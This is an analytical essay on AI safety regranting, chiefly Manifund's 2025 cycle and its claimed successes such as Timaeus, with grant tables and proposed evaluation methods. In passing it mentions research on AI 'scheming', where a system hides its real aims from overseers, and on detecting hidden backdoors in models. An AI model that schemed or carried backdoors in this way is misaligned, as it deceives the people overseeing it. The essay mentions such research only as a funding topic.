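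Regranting may have made the collapse harder on grantees in one respect. The fund leaned towards regrantors without easy access to money, and they found students, people between careers and new founders. An established institute can often survive a missed payment or hire a lawyer, but someone who has given up a salary for a year's grant may have neither savings nor legal help. A program that funds such people has more reason than most to have the cash in hand before it makes grants, and to pay promptly.

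### The review that never appeared

The fund intended to assess the trial in October, looking more systematically at the quality of the grants and the progress of the new projects. It was also working on a standard method for estimating cost-effectiveness. The staff resigned less than six weeks after the regrantors' six months ended. The fund does not appear to have published the review or any results from assigning people to the programs partly at random.

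Even a finished comparison between regrantors and recommenders might have been hard to interpret, because a few grants accounted for much of the money. The grant to Elicit was more than twice as large as the 110 smallest regrants combined, so a comparison by dollars could have depended on whether a regrantor or a recommender had backed it. A comparison by number of grants would have been less sensitive to any single grant, but would mostly have reflected the small ones.

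Parker Whitfill, who had suggested learning from the random assignment, also proposed two other tests. The fund could compare projects that barely met the funding cutoff with projects that barely missed it, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from the money. Or it could approve some grants at random. The open call had already produced reviewers' scores, which would have been a good start on the first test.

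Much less information is publicly available now. By December 2022 the fund's database had gone offline, and Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, could find only archived copies of its lists from shortly before the collapse. These looked shorter than expected and may be incomplete. A reader had earlier noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, listed on 31 August, had disappeared from the site.

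Someone could still use the archived list of regrants to find out what each grantee has done since 2022 and compare the results with those of the open-call projects. This would show whether the regrantors picked people who went on to do well, but not what difference the money made. The comparison Whitfill wanted also requires data on rejected projects, and the Future Fund had promised to keep applications private.

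## Where Manifund's regranted money went

Manifund's list of grants is still online, unlike the Future Fund's, and shows the regrantor, date and amount for each grant. On 6 July 2026, Manifund reported that 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects since 2023, in 331 grants. That is an average of about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project.

By November 2026, Neel Nanda had made two more grants and Ryan Kidd had made 11 more, according to their Manifund account pages, *Neel Nanda* and *Ryan Kidd*. These 13 grants totaled about $81,000.

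Manifund gives the most detail about its 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The 146 grants in that cycle total $1.98 million. Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest $1,000, so the calculations below are approximate.

### What counts as a grant

Manifund counts a grant each time a regrantor sends money to a project, so one project can appear more than once, as 30 of the 88 do. AI Digest, for example, appears seven times. Joel Becker gave it $72,000 in four payments between July and December 2025, and Nanda, Austin Chen and Thomas Larsen made one grant each. None of the seven grants was larger than $32,000, but together they made AI Digest the sixth-largest recipient of the cycle.

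One recipient can also have several projects. Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, had separate projects for his move into AI safety, a study of AI hacking abilities, and Lyptus Research, the group he then founded. Lyptus ranks second among the projects, with $150,000, and Peters's three projects together received $223,000.

| 2025 cycle | Per grant | Per project |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 146 | 88 |
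| Mean | $13,600 | $22,500 |
| Median | $6,250 | $7,500 |

The means are far above the medians because a few projects received far more than the rest. Regrantors made 72 grants of $5,000 or less, almost half of all grants, but these add up to only 9% of the money. Six grants of more than $50,000 account for a third of the total. The eight largest projects received $1.1 million, or 56% of the total.

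### How unevenly regrantors spent

Nanda, Becker and Kidd gave away just over half the money.

| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Average grant | Most to one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | $20,400 | $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $31,900 | $150,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $213,000 | $5,600 | $20,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $18,600 | $97,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
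| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $13,600 | $24,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $3,100 | $10,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $8,300 | $25,000 |
| Two others | 3 | $200 | $67 | $50 and $100 |

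The regrantors spent their budgets very differently. Kidd and Chen made 47% of the grants with 15% of the money, while Bates and Perez made two grants each. A small average grant doesn't necessarily mean that a regrantor was more careful or found more obscure projects. For example, Kidd gave $5,000 to Forethought, which researches the transition to superintelligent AI and had already raised millions.

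Regrantors' budgets were also unequal. Nanda's account received $250,000 around the start of the cycle and another $127,000 over the following months. He had spent less than half of his previous $250,000 when the new money began to arrive, so he had about $510,000 available in total. A regrantor with that much will almost inevitably rank above one with $100,000, however active each of them is.

Nanda's leftover money also makes it harder to tell how much of their budgets regrantors used. Manifund reports that they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, or 95%, but does not say whether that budget includes money left from earlier cycles. If it does not, regrantors had more than $2.1 million available and spent a smaller share of it.

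Some of Manifund's other totals differ slightly. In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), Manifund counted 13 regrantors in the 2025 program, but its list of grants includes 14 people. Two of them, Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman, gave $100 each, so only 12 spent a meaningful amount. Manifund had also announced raising $2.25 million, more than the $2.1 million budget. The 5% it asks donors to add for its own costs would explain most of the difference. It gives its all-time regranting budget as $5.2 million but reports spending $5.1 million, and unspent money could account for that gap.

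### Were the largest recipients new?

When Manifund announced the 2025 program, it said regrantors could seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 were in that range, and they accounted for 63% of the money. But a grant of that size can also go to an organization that already has plenty of other funders, so the eight largest projects give a better idea of how much money went into starting something new.

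| Project | Received | Regrantors | New or established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Established |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | New |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Established |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Established |
| Feature film about humans losing influence to AI | $100,000 | 2 | New |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Established, but small |
| Research on how AIs coordinate without communicating | $80,000 | 3 | Unclear |
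| *Asterisk* blogging fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | New program at an existing magazine |

Forethought, Lightcone and Apart together received $615,000, or 31% of the money in the cycle. Lyptus, the film and the fellowship received $320,000, or 16%. Counting Peters's two earlier grants would raise that share to 20%. On this classification, regrantors seeded new projects but put more money into a few organizations that were already running.

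**Forethought.** Forethought was a young organization, but it didn't need regrantors to discover it. In its application, which Manifund published, it reported raising $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, although Manifund steers regrantors away from organizations with more than $1 million in funding. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors. The philosopher Will MacAskill is one of its leaders, and it had published more than 20 research papers in its first year.

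Regrantors still knew useful things about it. Nanda, who gave $200,000, had invited the application. Perez, who gave $100,000, used the work in his own research and said it had suggested several areas that he and some of his collaborators "hadn't previously considered or prioritized". He already knew this firsthand, though a foundation could have learned it by interviewing him.

Neither reason shows that the grants changed much. Forethought said more money would let it hire additional researchers, and it may well have used the $365,000 to do so. But the sum was only about 7% of what it had already raised in a year, and Coefficient Giving or one of Longview's donors could have provided it. Forethought was neither new nor overlooked, so the case for these grants depends on it being better than the alternatives.

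**Lightcone Infrastructure.** Lightcone was older still. It built the version of the LessWrong forum that launched in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. But Mangla wrote that it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects", and Larsen gave a similar reason. Manifund advises regrantors not to overthink whether the largest funder knows about a project, since that funder may be unable to support it for reasons such as reputation, or may be wrong about its value.

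The grants to Lightcone therefore fit regranting's aim of funding work that large foundations won't support, but not its aim of seeding new projects. Manifund users outside the regranting program also gave Lightcone about $103,000 through the same page.

**Apart Research** trains people in AI safety research and publishes work with them. Apart warned in its appeal that its funding would end in June 2025, and Ngo gave $100,000 that month. He said its approach was probably the best way to do outreach, because it gets people to run experiments themselves. Leech, who gave $5,000, pointed out that several similar groups also struggled to get money from institutions.

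Kidd had first given Apart $5,000 more than a year earlier, so it was not new to regrantors. But a grant to an organization that is running out of money can do as much good as a grant that starts one. Ngo's $100,000 was about three quarters of the $135,000 Apart raised on Manifund, so without it Apart might have had to make cuts.

### The winter of established organizations

Most of the money for these three organizations went out within three months.

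| Period | All regrants | To Forethought, Lightcone and Apart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | $930,000 | $125,000 | 13% |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $731,000 | $490,000 | 67% |
| March to June 2026 | $320,000 | $0 | 0% |

One explanation is that regrantors had used up their best ideas and gave their remaining money to organizations they already trusted. Hobbhahn's reasons for his grants support this. He had wanted to fund individuals studying "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. After giving about $41,000 in seven grants, mostly for technical research and software, he put about half of his remaining money into Lightcone. He acknowledged that this was "not in the category of things I wanted to fund", but he thought Lightcone's conference center was worth supporting.

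Hobbhahn may not have needed to spend the money that winter, since Nanda had carried a large balance from one cycle into the next. Waiting would have kept $25,000 available for the researchers he had originally wanted to support. It would also have delayed work he considered valuable, with no guarantee better applicants would appear.

Another explanation is that the organizations asked for money then. Many charities raise funds around the end of the year, and Forethought's application linked to a fundraiser. The pattern also reversed in the spring, when the three received nothing and Lyptus received almost half of the money. Regrantors who had run out of new projects would have been more likely to keep funding familiar ones.

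Forty-three percent of the money in the 2025 cycle went out in 2026, so calendar-year comparisons need some care. About $1.14 million of the cycle's grants went out in 2025, roughly a fifth of the $5.9 million that Manifund moved across all its programs that year. The $1.14 million excludes any grants made from January to March, before the cycle began.

### Lyptus Research, from one engineer to an empty pot

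Becker's grants to Peters are the clearest example of seeding in the cycle. Becker then worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. One of its measures, the "time horizon", is the length of task an AI model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In his spare time, Peters had used the method to study hacking.

Becker thought his colleagues were more excited about Peters than about any other outsider building directly on METR's work. Peters could spend only about a day and a half a week on it, largely for lack of funding. Becker asked him to submit a proposal and in September 2025 paid the full $32,000 he requested, enough for him to work four days a week for three months. Peters had two other applications pending, one of them with Open Philanthropy, according to Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software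 Engineering*. Another funder might therefore have supported him eventually, but Becker had seen enough of his work to fund him first.

Becker added $41,000 for a second project. In April 2026 Peters's new group published its study of hacking abilities, which compared AI models with ten professional security practitioners. Peters had also started research on how AI systems choose when to attack, but did not finish it. He later reported spending about $70,000 on the published study and $20,000 on his move into the field. The two grants came to $73,000, and he covered some of the shortfall himself.

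The group was out of money by then. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026), Lyptus Research asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while it registered as a charity and prepared larger applications. The budget included $20,000 in back pay for Peters.

Becker recommended the full amount. He thought the study was careful and did not exaggerate its findings, but guessed that the latest AI models would already complete all of its tasks. He therefore wanted much harder tasks, though after talking with a colleague he was less sure that they had to involve hacking. He also told Peters that he was asking for too little, because small requests meant more rounds of fundraising. Peters responded with two six-month budgets, for $300,000 and $600,000. The larger one would pay for professional hackers and AI systems to attack the same businesses,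 with the owners' consent, so that the group could compare the hackers with the AI systems.

Becker could add only $50,000 because that was all he had left. Peters withdrew the full $150,000 that Becker had given, which was half of the smaller budget. Becker then approached other funders on the group's behalf.

These grants show what one regrantor with inside knowledge can do. In seven months, Becker helped turn Lyptus from a part-time project into a three-person organization that listed no earlier funding except his. But Lyptus depended almost entirely on his judgment and budget. Of the $351,000 he gave away in the cycle, 64% went to work that Peters led.

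Dividing the money among regrantors also meant that one could run out while another had money left. When Becker ran out, Nanda's account still held about $80,000. Nanda may have had other plans for it, or may not have shared Becker's opinion of Lyptus. A foundation with a single budget would at least have compared Lyptus with other uses of the money. Manifund could tell regrantors who have money left when a colleague runs out partway through funding a project, and let them decide whether to contribute.

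### Travel money and career changes

Manifund counts travel and career grants among the best regrants. They were fairly common in the 2025 cycle but used little of the money.

Kidd made all eight of the grants that were clearly for travel or presenting work at a conference. They ranged from $500 to $3,000 and totaled about $10,800, half a percent of the money. He gave $502 to help someone attend a conference in person from China, and $600 for an urgent request from someone presenting a poster in Tokyo. Regranting suits such requests because the deadlines are short and the sums are so small that a committee's review could easily cost more than the grant.

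One of the eight, for $1,300, was retroactive and went to somebody who had already presented a poster. The money could not have determined whether they took part, unless they had expected to be repaid. It may still have helped if they had spent more than they could afford.

Grants for individuals' careers were larger. Becker gave $38,000 for general career support in addition to Peters's $32,000, and Hobbhahn paid $20,000 in two installments for three months of full-time programming on Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Together with the travel money, these grants came to about $101,000, or 5% of the total. The share for individuals must be higher, because independent researchers also received grants for projects, but Manifund's list does not separate individuals from organizations.

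A small share of the money can produce a large share of the benefit. The $200,000 that Nanda gave Forethought could have funded six grants the size of Peters's first, provided there were six more people as promising as Peters. Becker had found Peters through colleagues who already followed his work, and it is doubtful that any regrantor knew of that many similar candidates.

### Sleep, chickens and free speech

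A few regrantors used their freedom to fund other causes. Judging by their titles, 13 of the 88 projects had no clear connection to AI. They received about $58,000, or 3% of the money. Four regrantors together gave $1,150 towards an experiment on reducing people's need for sleep. Chen gave $5,000 to a project on eligibility for organ donation and $400 to a campaign against killing male chicks. Abramovitch funded videos about free speech in the United Kingdom and a YouTube channel about the study of progress.

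Most of these grants were small, and Chen contributed to ten of the 13 projects. But Abramovitch's two grants totaled $28,000, almost 30% of what he gave in the cycle. A donor who supports the program as a whole might accept the 3% as a consequence of letting regrantors follow their own judgment. Someone who wants to give specifically to AI safety would do better to look at each regrantor's past grants before choosing one.

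Project titles are an imperfect guide to what the grants funded. "Philanthropic advising", which received $50,000 from Nanda, could mean advising donors on AI safety or on something else. The title also doesn't show whether the project was new.

### What Manifund does not record

A list of grants leaves out the projects regrantors turned down. The site shows proposals that were never funded, but outsiders cannot tell whether a regrantor rejected them or never read them. Outsiders know how many projects Becker passed over in 2023 only because he wrote about it. Without similar information from other regrantors, nobody can calculate how selective regrantors are or check whether the projects they rejected did just as well as the ones they funded.

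The list also doesn't show how much time regrantors spent on their grants. Perez gave away half as much money as Kidd but made only two grants, so Kidd's 38 may have taken him much longer.

The amount Manifund lists as "raised overall" beside each large project could also easily mislead donors, because it includes only money given through that project's page. Forethought's figure is $365,000, the same as the total from regrantors, so they appear to be its only funders. Forethought had raised $5.2 million elsewhere, but only its application mentions this.

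The record also has a few gaps and inconsistencies. Nanda's account shows a $1,500 grant to a workshop in 2025 that is missing from the program's list. On Kidd's account page, an older $20,000 payment is described only as "Project deleted", which shows that a public record can lose information years after the money is paid. Lyptus dated its second grant to November 2025, while Manifund dated it to January 2026, so the timing of individual grants may be off by a couple of months. These problems would not change the overall picture of the 2025 cycle much.

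The most serious gap is in follow-up. Peters posted a report with his results, his abandoned research and a breakdown of his costs, but Manifund has not published comparable reports for every grant. Richardson's 2025 review covered some of Manifund's favorite regrants and some poor fits, not a representative sample. For its 2026 appeal, Manifund asked the AI system Claude to rank regrants in retrospect, then presented six of its top eight as successes. Because that ranking was used to find the best grants, it is weak evidence of what the typical $6,000 grant achieved.

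Manifund could find out with fairly little work. If it picked 20 of the 88 projects at random and spent three hours on each, the review would take 60 hours, about as long as Becker needed to give away $51,000 in 2023. A random sample could miss the one project that justified all the others, so Manifund would also have to check the eight largest. That would add 24 hours at most and cover more than half the money.

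## Whether the successful grants show that regranting works

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argued for regranting mainly by citing its best past grants. It said that because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of ...". It named six successes, one of which covers two grants that later led to joint work. The seven recipients got about $741,000, roughly a quarter of what regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle.

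| Recipient | Regranted | Other funding at the time | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None yet, two applications pending | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Small gifts through the same page | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | $25,000 from Emergent Ventures at about the same time | Research tool used by DeepMind and Anthropic |
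| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | A second gift of $25,000 | Leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | None listed | Standard test for removing hazardous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | No outside grants, budget of $35,000 a year | Five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2 million | About 40 staff |

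### What the money paid for

Neuronpedia began as an online game in which players explained what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. Austin Chen paid its founder, Johnny Lin, $2,500 for a demonstration that Lin had already built. Chen estimated that such work would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, and he was unsure whether it would ever help AI safety. Lin later replaced the game with a reference tool for researchers. According to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, his grant money had run out by February 2024, and he paid the bills himself until the Long-Term Future Fund supported him. Lin thanked Manifund's staff for "being our first donors", and Chen considers the grant one of his most prescient. The grant was a good bet on Lin, but it paid for very little of what researchers use today.

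Bloom also succeeded with a project other than the one he proposed. He had planned to study the inner workings of small models that move around a grid. Four months into the grant, he reported on Manifund that progress had been slower than expected and that he could not claim to have advanced alignment or the study of models' inner workings much. With his donors' agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognize. He later released a widely used software library for them and worked with DeepMind.

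Bloom mentioned in a comment that DeepMind had turned him down for a job around the time of the grant, so the regrant may have kept him doing this research. A committee that had approved a detailed plan might also have been slower to let him change it. But a second donor gave Bloom as much as the regrantor did, Neel Nanda supervised the new work, and Lightspeed Grants paid for the next six months.

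Long called his grant "absolutely clutch". He wrote in his final report that he had used the time to finish his paper with Ethan Perez on what AI systems' statements about themselves can reveal about their moral status, and that the paper had grown into a small research program. Becker had expected Long to do that paper anyway, so the grant probably sped it up. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in the first welfare evaluation that a developer had officially commissioned. Long did not say in his report that the five weeks had led to Eleos.

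ChinaTalk is a better example of a regrant that other funders were unlikely to match. Jordan Schneider ran this newsletter and podcast part-time and supported himself with consulting. Becker thought philanthropists avoided the subject because they knew little about China and feared the politics. The $38,000 was slightly more than a year's budget. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, praised ChinaTalk's early reporting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and found that its subscribers had risen from 26,000 to 51,000 since the first grant. He also wrote that it was already doing well in late 2023 and had continued to do so. According to ChinaTalk's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, the newsletter and podcast had a combined audience of more than 35,000 when it applied. Without the regrants, Schneider would probably have kept publishing but stayed part-time for longer.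 ChinaTalk now lists Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and Anthropic among its past funders.

The WMDP grant helped pay for a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, published when most tests for hazardous knowledge were private, according to the abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The researchers reported no other funding when they applied. But the regrantor's organization produced the questions with the company Scale AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*. Because two established organizations were involved, the project might have raised the $190,000 elsewhere.

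Apollo received about 45% of the money on the list, more than any other grantee, although it fits the usual case for regranting least well. It already had eight employees and about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the regrantors gave anything. Manifund admitted that this made the grant less exciting. Apollo has since built some of the best-known tests for scheming, but the regrantors supplied only about a seventh of its early funding.

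### Where the 53 comes from

Manifund's boldest claim is that the four regrants to Timaeus were worth more than Manifund's entire regranting budget so far. It reaches this result in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) by treating Timaeus as a startup and the regrantors as early investors.

1. Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, and Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund credits 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
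2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, nearly all of it from Manifund's regrantors and a $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives 53.
3. The regrantors' $143,000 grows by the same factor, to $7.6 million. Manifund's regranting budget since 2023 comes to $5.2 million.

For the second step, Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" each year, as a company might sell 20% of itself for $600,000 and later another 20% for $32 million. Investors in that company would have decided that it was worth 53 times as much as before. Manifund also treats all the donations in a year as one funding round.

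The 20% in the first step is cautious. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Manifund allowed that Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, might have deserved much of the credit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as a new organization led by Irving and does not mention Timaeus in connection with the grant. If Timaeus deserved half the credit, the regrants would be worth $19 million.

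But Manifund made a mistake in its own favor in the third step. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself every year, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have cut the 2023 investors' stake by a fifth, leaving about half of it after all three. The regrants would then have grown 27-fold, to $3.9 million. On Manifund's assumptions, they would be worth more than $5.2 million only if Timaeus had sold less than about 12% a year.

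Some of the $160 million is also uncertain. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. With the base alone, the multiple is 36 and the regrants are worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the budget they are meant to exceed.

The calculation also gives a much lower value for the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving made two grants to Timaeus that year, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* records $1,557,000 for operating expenses, which is probably the smaller grant. Based on those two grants, the multiple at the end of 2025 was about 6 and the regrants were worth $835,000. The rest of the $7.6 million comes from one decision by one funder in 2026.

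### What a large grant measures

Investors pay more for a company because they expect to get more money out of it. Coefficient Giving will spend up to $160 million on Resolution, and its only return will be whatever the research does for the world. The grant is a cost of that research, so Manifund's multiple would still be 53 even if Resolution spent all the money and learned nothing.

The grant shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the people involved, and its opinion of the Timaeus half of the team is informed, because it had already funded them twice. But Resolution announced the $160 million in July 2026, only a month after its founding, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant therefore reflects Coefficient Giving's expectations for an organization too new to have accomplished much.

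The growth in Timaeus's funding also depends on things the regrantors had no part in. Resolution plans to pay salaries well above the usual level for nonprofits and to buy a lot of computing power, so the work is expensive as well as promising. Part of the growth reflects an increase in AI safety funding in general. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. According to Manifund, Longview more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025.

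Small early gifts can produce even larger multiples. Long raised $12,020 through Manifund, and Eleos later raised more than $2 million, about 166 times as much. By this method, a user who gave Long $50 in 2023 created $8,300 of value, a return three times as high as the one on Timaeus. The multiple is high mainly because Long asked for very little in 2023.

Research results would be a better measure. When the first Timaeus project ended, the group's leader, Jesse Hoogland, called the project a "major success" because experiments had confirmed its main predictions about how neural networks learn. The team had completed two of its proposed analyses and part of a third. Hoogland added that understanding networks was not enough and that the group now had to show its methods could help with alignment.

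The next project had mixed results. Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to pursue four lines of research and received $80,680. In his closing report of August 2026, Hoogland wrote that one line had led to a position paper and a conference paper, and that some ideas from another had gone into a paper funded by the AI Security Institute. The team never built its proposed detector for hidden "backdoors" in models, and it did not pursue the fourth line. Other researchers independently completed similar work on backdoors, with good results.

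To judge the value of the first grant, a funder can ask both whether Timaeus would have found other money and whether someone else would have made the same discoveries, as happened with the backdoor project.

### How much depended on the regrants

A donor's impact depends on whether other donors would have funded the same project, whereas an investor who bought early shares in a successful company owns them even if ten other people were waiting to buy. What the regrants achieved is therefore the $7.6 million multiplied by the share of the growth that would not have happened without them.

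| Share of growth credited to the regrants | Value of the regrants | Needed from each dollar of other regrants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.6 million | Nothing |
| 68% | $5.2 million | Nothing |
| 50% | $3.8 million | 27 cents |
| 10% | $0.76 million | 88 cents |

The value of Timaeus alone covers the cost of the whole program only if at least 68% of Timaeus's growth depended on the regrants. The last column shows how much value each dollar regranted to other grantees would have to produce for the program to break even.

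Neither Hoogland nor Richardson, who was on Manifund's staff, described anything close to 68%. Hoogland said the money let his team start "months earlier" and probably helped with later funders. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later funding anyway, though this was not guaranteed. Two larger funders already had its applications, and one paid $455,000 that fall.

If "probable" means a 70% chance that Timaeus would have found money anyway, the regrants deserve full credit in the other 30% of cases. In the 70%, they brought its work forward, perhaps by three of the 35 months between the first regrant and the Resolution grant. If every month counts equally, that adds another 6%, for a total of 36%, or $2.7 million. This is a rough estimate, and it accepts everything else in Manifund's calculation, including the treatment of later funding as a benefit.

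By that estimate, the grant returned about 19 times its cost, which is not enough to pay for the whole program. Even if it gets only 10% of the credit, it returned five times its cost. Manifund exaggerated when it claimed that one grant justified the whole program, but it has good reason to think the grant was excellent.

The program as a whole could also have paid off under this estimate, since hits-based giving relies on a few large successes to make up for weaker grants. At 50% credit, the remaining $5 million or so would need to have produced only 27 cents of value per dollar. Some of that could have come from ChinaTalk and Bloom, and more from a few unnoticed successes.

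Manifund concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. This is true if the project's results arrive in time for that company to use them. Three months make much less difference if the results arrive years before then or too late, or if the company ignores them.

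Pending applications can also be weaker evidence than they look, because each funder may be waiting for another to pay. A commenter on Manifund's account of Timaeus had read that evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support projects they expected Coefficient Giving to fund. An applicant may then interest several funders and still receive no money. The commenter proposed that large funders reimburse whoever supported a project first, to give small funders a reason to act quickly on projects that others were likely to want.

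Such repayments would also show what the early grants were worth to someone else. Manifund imagines its regrantors selling their stake in Timaeus when it merged and spending the proceeds on new projects, but it does not name a funder willing to pay $7.6 million for that stake, or even to repay the original $143,000.

### Seven out of 201

By July 2026, Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects. If one in 30 early AI safety projects became well known no matter who funded them, regrantors with no special judgment would have about seven successes to name. The one-in-30 rate is hypothetical, and the true rate could be far lower, in which case seven successes would be impressive. Donors need an estimate of the true rate to judge whether the regrantors' successes came from skill or luck.

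Selecting the best cases is less of a problem for the claim that past grants were worth their cost. If Timaeus really produced $5.2 million of additional value, that value counts whether Manifund chose the example in advance or found it afterwards, and the grants together produced at least that much if the others did no harm. But Manifund has probably overestimated the value of the project with the highest estimate out of 201, since that project ranks first partly because it did well and partly because errors raised its estimate.

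The seven successes might not show donors in 2026 how future grants would turn out. All seven began in 2023 or early 2024, when budgets were smaller and safety researchers had fewer funders to ask, and only some of the regrantors behind them were on Manifund's list for 2026. Donors could better predict the next program's results from a record that also included the ordinary grants from those years.

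In the same weeks as the Neuronpedia grant, Chen gave $500 each to a solar energy app and a project on robotic limbs, Manifund reported at the time. Neither appears among the successes. Nothing suggests that they failed, but a donor who hears only about the $2,500 grant gets a false idea of how often such small grants succeed.

One of Richardson's favorite grants was less successful. Gavin Leech published his 2024 overview of AI safety research as promised, but readers gave it about half as many votes as the previous edition. He did not produce the more expensive, polished version for policymakers, and put the extra money towards the next edition instead. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant if he had known the result, but Nanda, who had helped fund it, was less sure that it had been particularly good.

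Several funders can also claim the same success. Neuronpedia received money from Manifund, Emergent Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, JueYan Zhang's fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and each could truthfully list it among its best grants. A donor who gave each funder full credit would count the same tool six times.

### A better test

The first step would be to follow up every grant from one program year, whether or not it succeeded. The best year to choose is 2023 because enough time has passed to see results. About 113 of the 201 projects received their regrants outside the 2025 cycle, nearly all of them earlier. Spending three hours on each of these 113 would take about 340 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate Becker used for Long, that would cost about $20,000, or 0.4% of what regrantors have given away. Because this review would cover grants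 from more than one year, it would also be less likely than a small random sample to miss a project like Timaeus.

Reviewers should look for papers, tools and decisions that other people used, and record fundraising separately. They should ask grantees what they would have done without the money, and check the answers. Grantees are likely to give answers that favor their funders, especially in reports that those funders publish. Records of grantees' applications to other programs at the time, with dates and results, would be more reliable evidence.

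The review should include proposals that nearly received money. Manifund's site still lists many unfunded proposals, and regrantors could identify the ones they seriously considered, such as the 16 that Becker investigated and passed over in 2023. If most of these applicants got equal funding elsewhere within six months, other funders would probably have supported many of the regrantors' choices too. If most gave up on their projects, the regrants made more difference. Regrantors presumably preferred the better proposals, so the comparison works best for close decisions.

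The grantmaking.ai round of 2026 could provide another comparison group. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications but had money for only 33, leaving 58 endorsed but unfunded. If 80% of the funded projects were still going after two years, compared with 50% of the others, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. Groups of this size are too small to establish a gap of ten percentage points.

Specialists could then rate the projects from short descriptions of each one's plan, cost and results, with the names of funders and regrantors removed. They would recognize Timaeus, but probably not a three-month study by somebody new to the field. Two or three specialists should rate each project independently, and none of them should have received money from the program or hope to receive it.

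Regrantors can make this easier by recording their expectations when they give. For example, Ryan Kidd wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that his donation was "not very counterfactual" because the organization had a large budget and an established record. If every regrantor stated the probability that a project would find the money elsewhere within six months, reviewers could later check those estimates and learn whose judgment to trust.

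Donors who want to support small AI safety projects can also give to a fund with professional grantmakers, so a regranting program has to do better than such a fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grants would make a good comparison, because its members voted on similar requests from similar people. Reviewers would match the two sets of grants by size, subject and year, then mix them and give them to the same raters. BlueDot's staff-run program could provide the comparison for newer grants. The comparison should count unpaid regrantors' hours as well as staff salaries.

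Even a careful study might not settle which method is better, because a few grants can determine the result. If one project in 100 becomes an exceptional success, a program that funds 100 projects has a 37% chance of finding none. A program with twice the success rate still has a 13% chance of finding none, so it could easily look worse in a given year. Researchers would need several years of data to compare the rare successes, but one year would be enough to compare the ordinary grants and find out how many grantees had another funder ready to pay.
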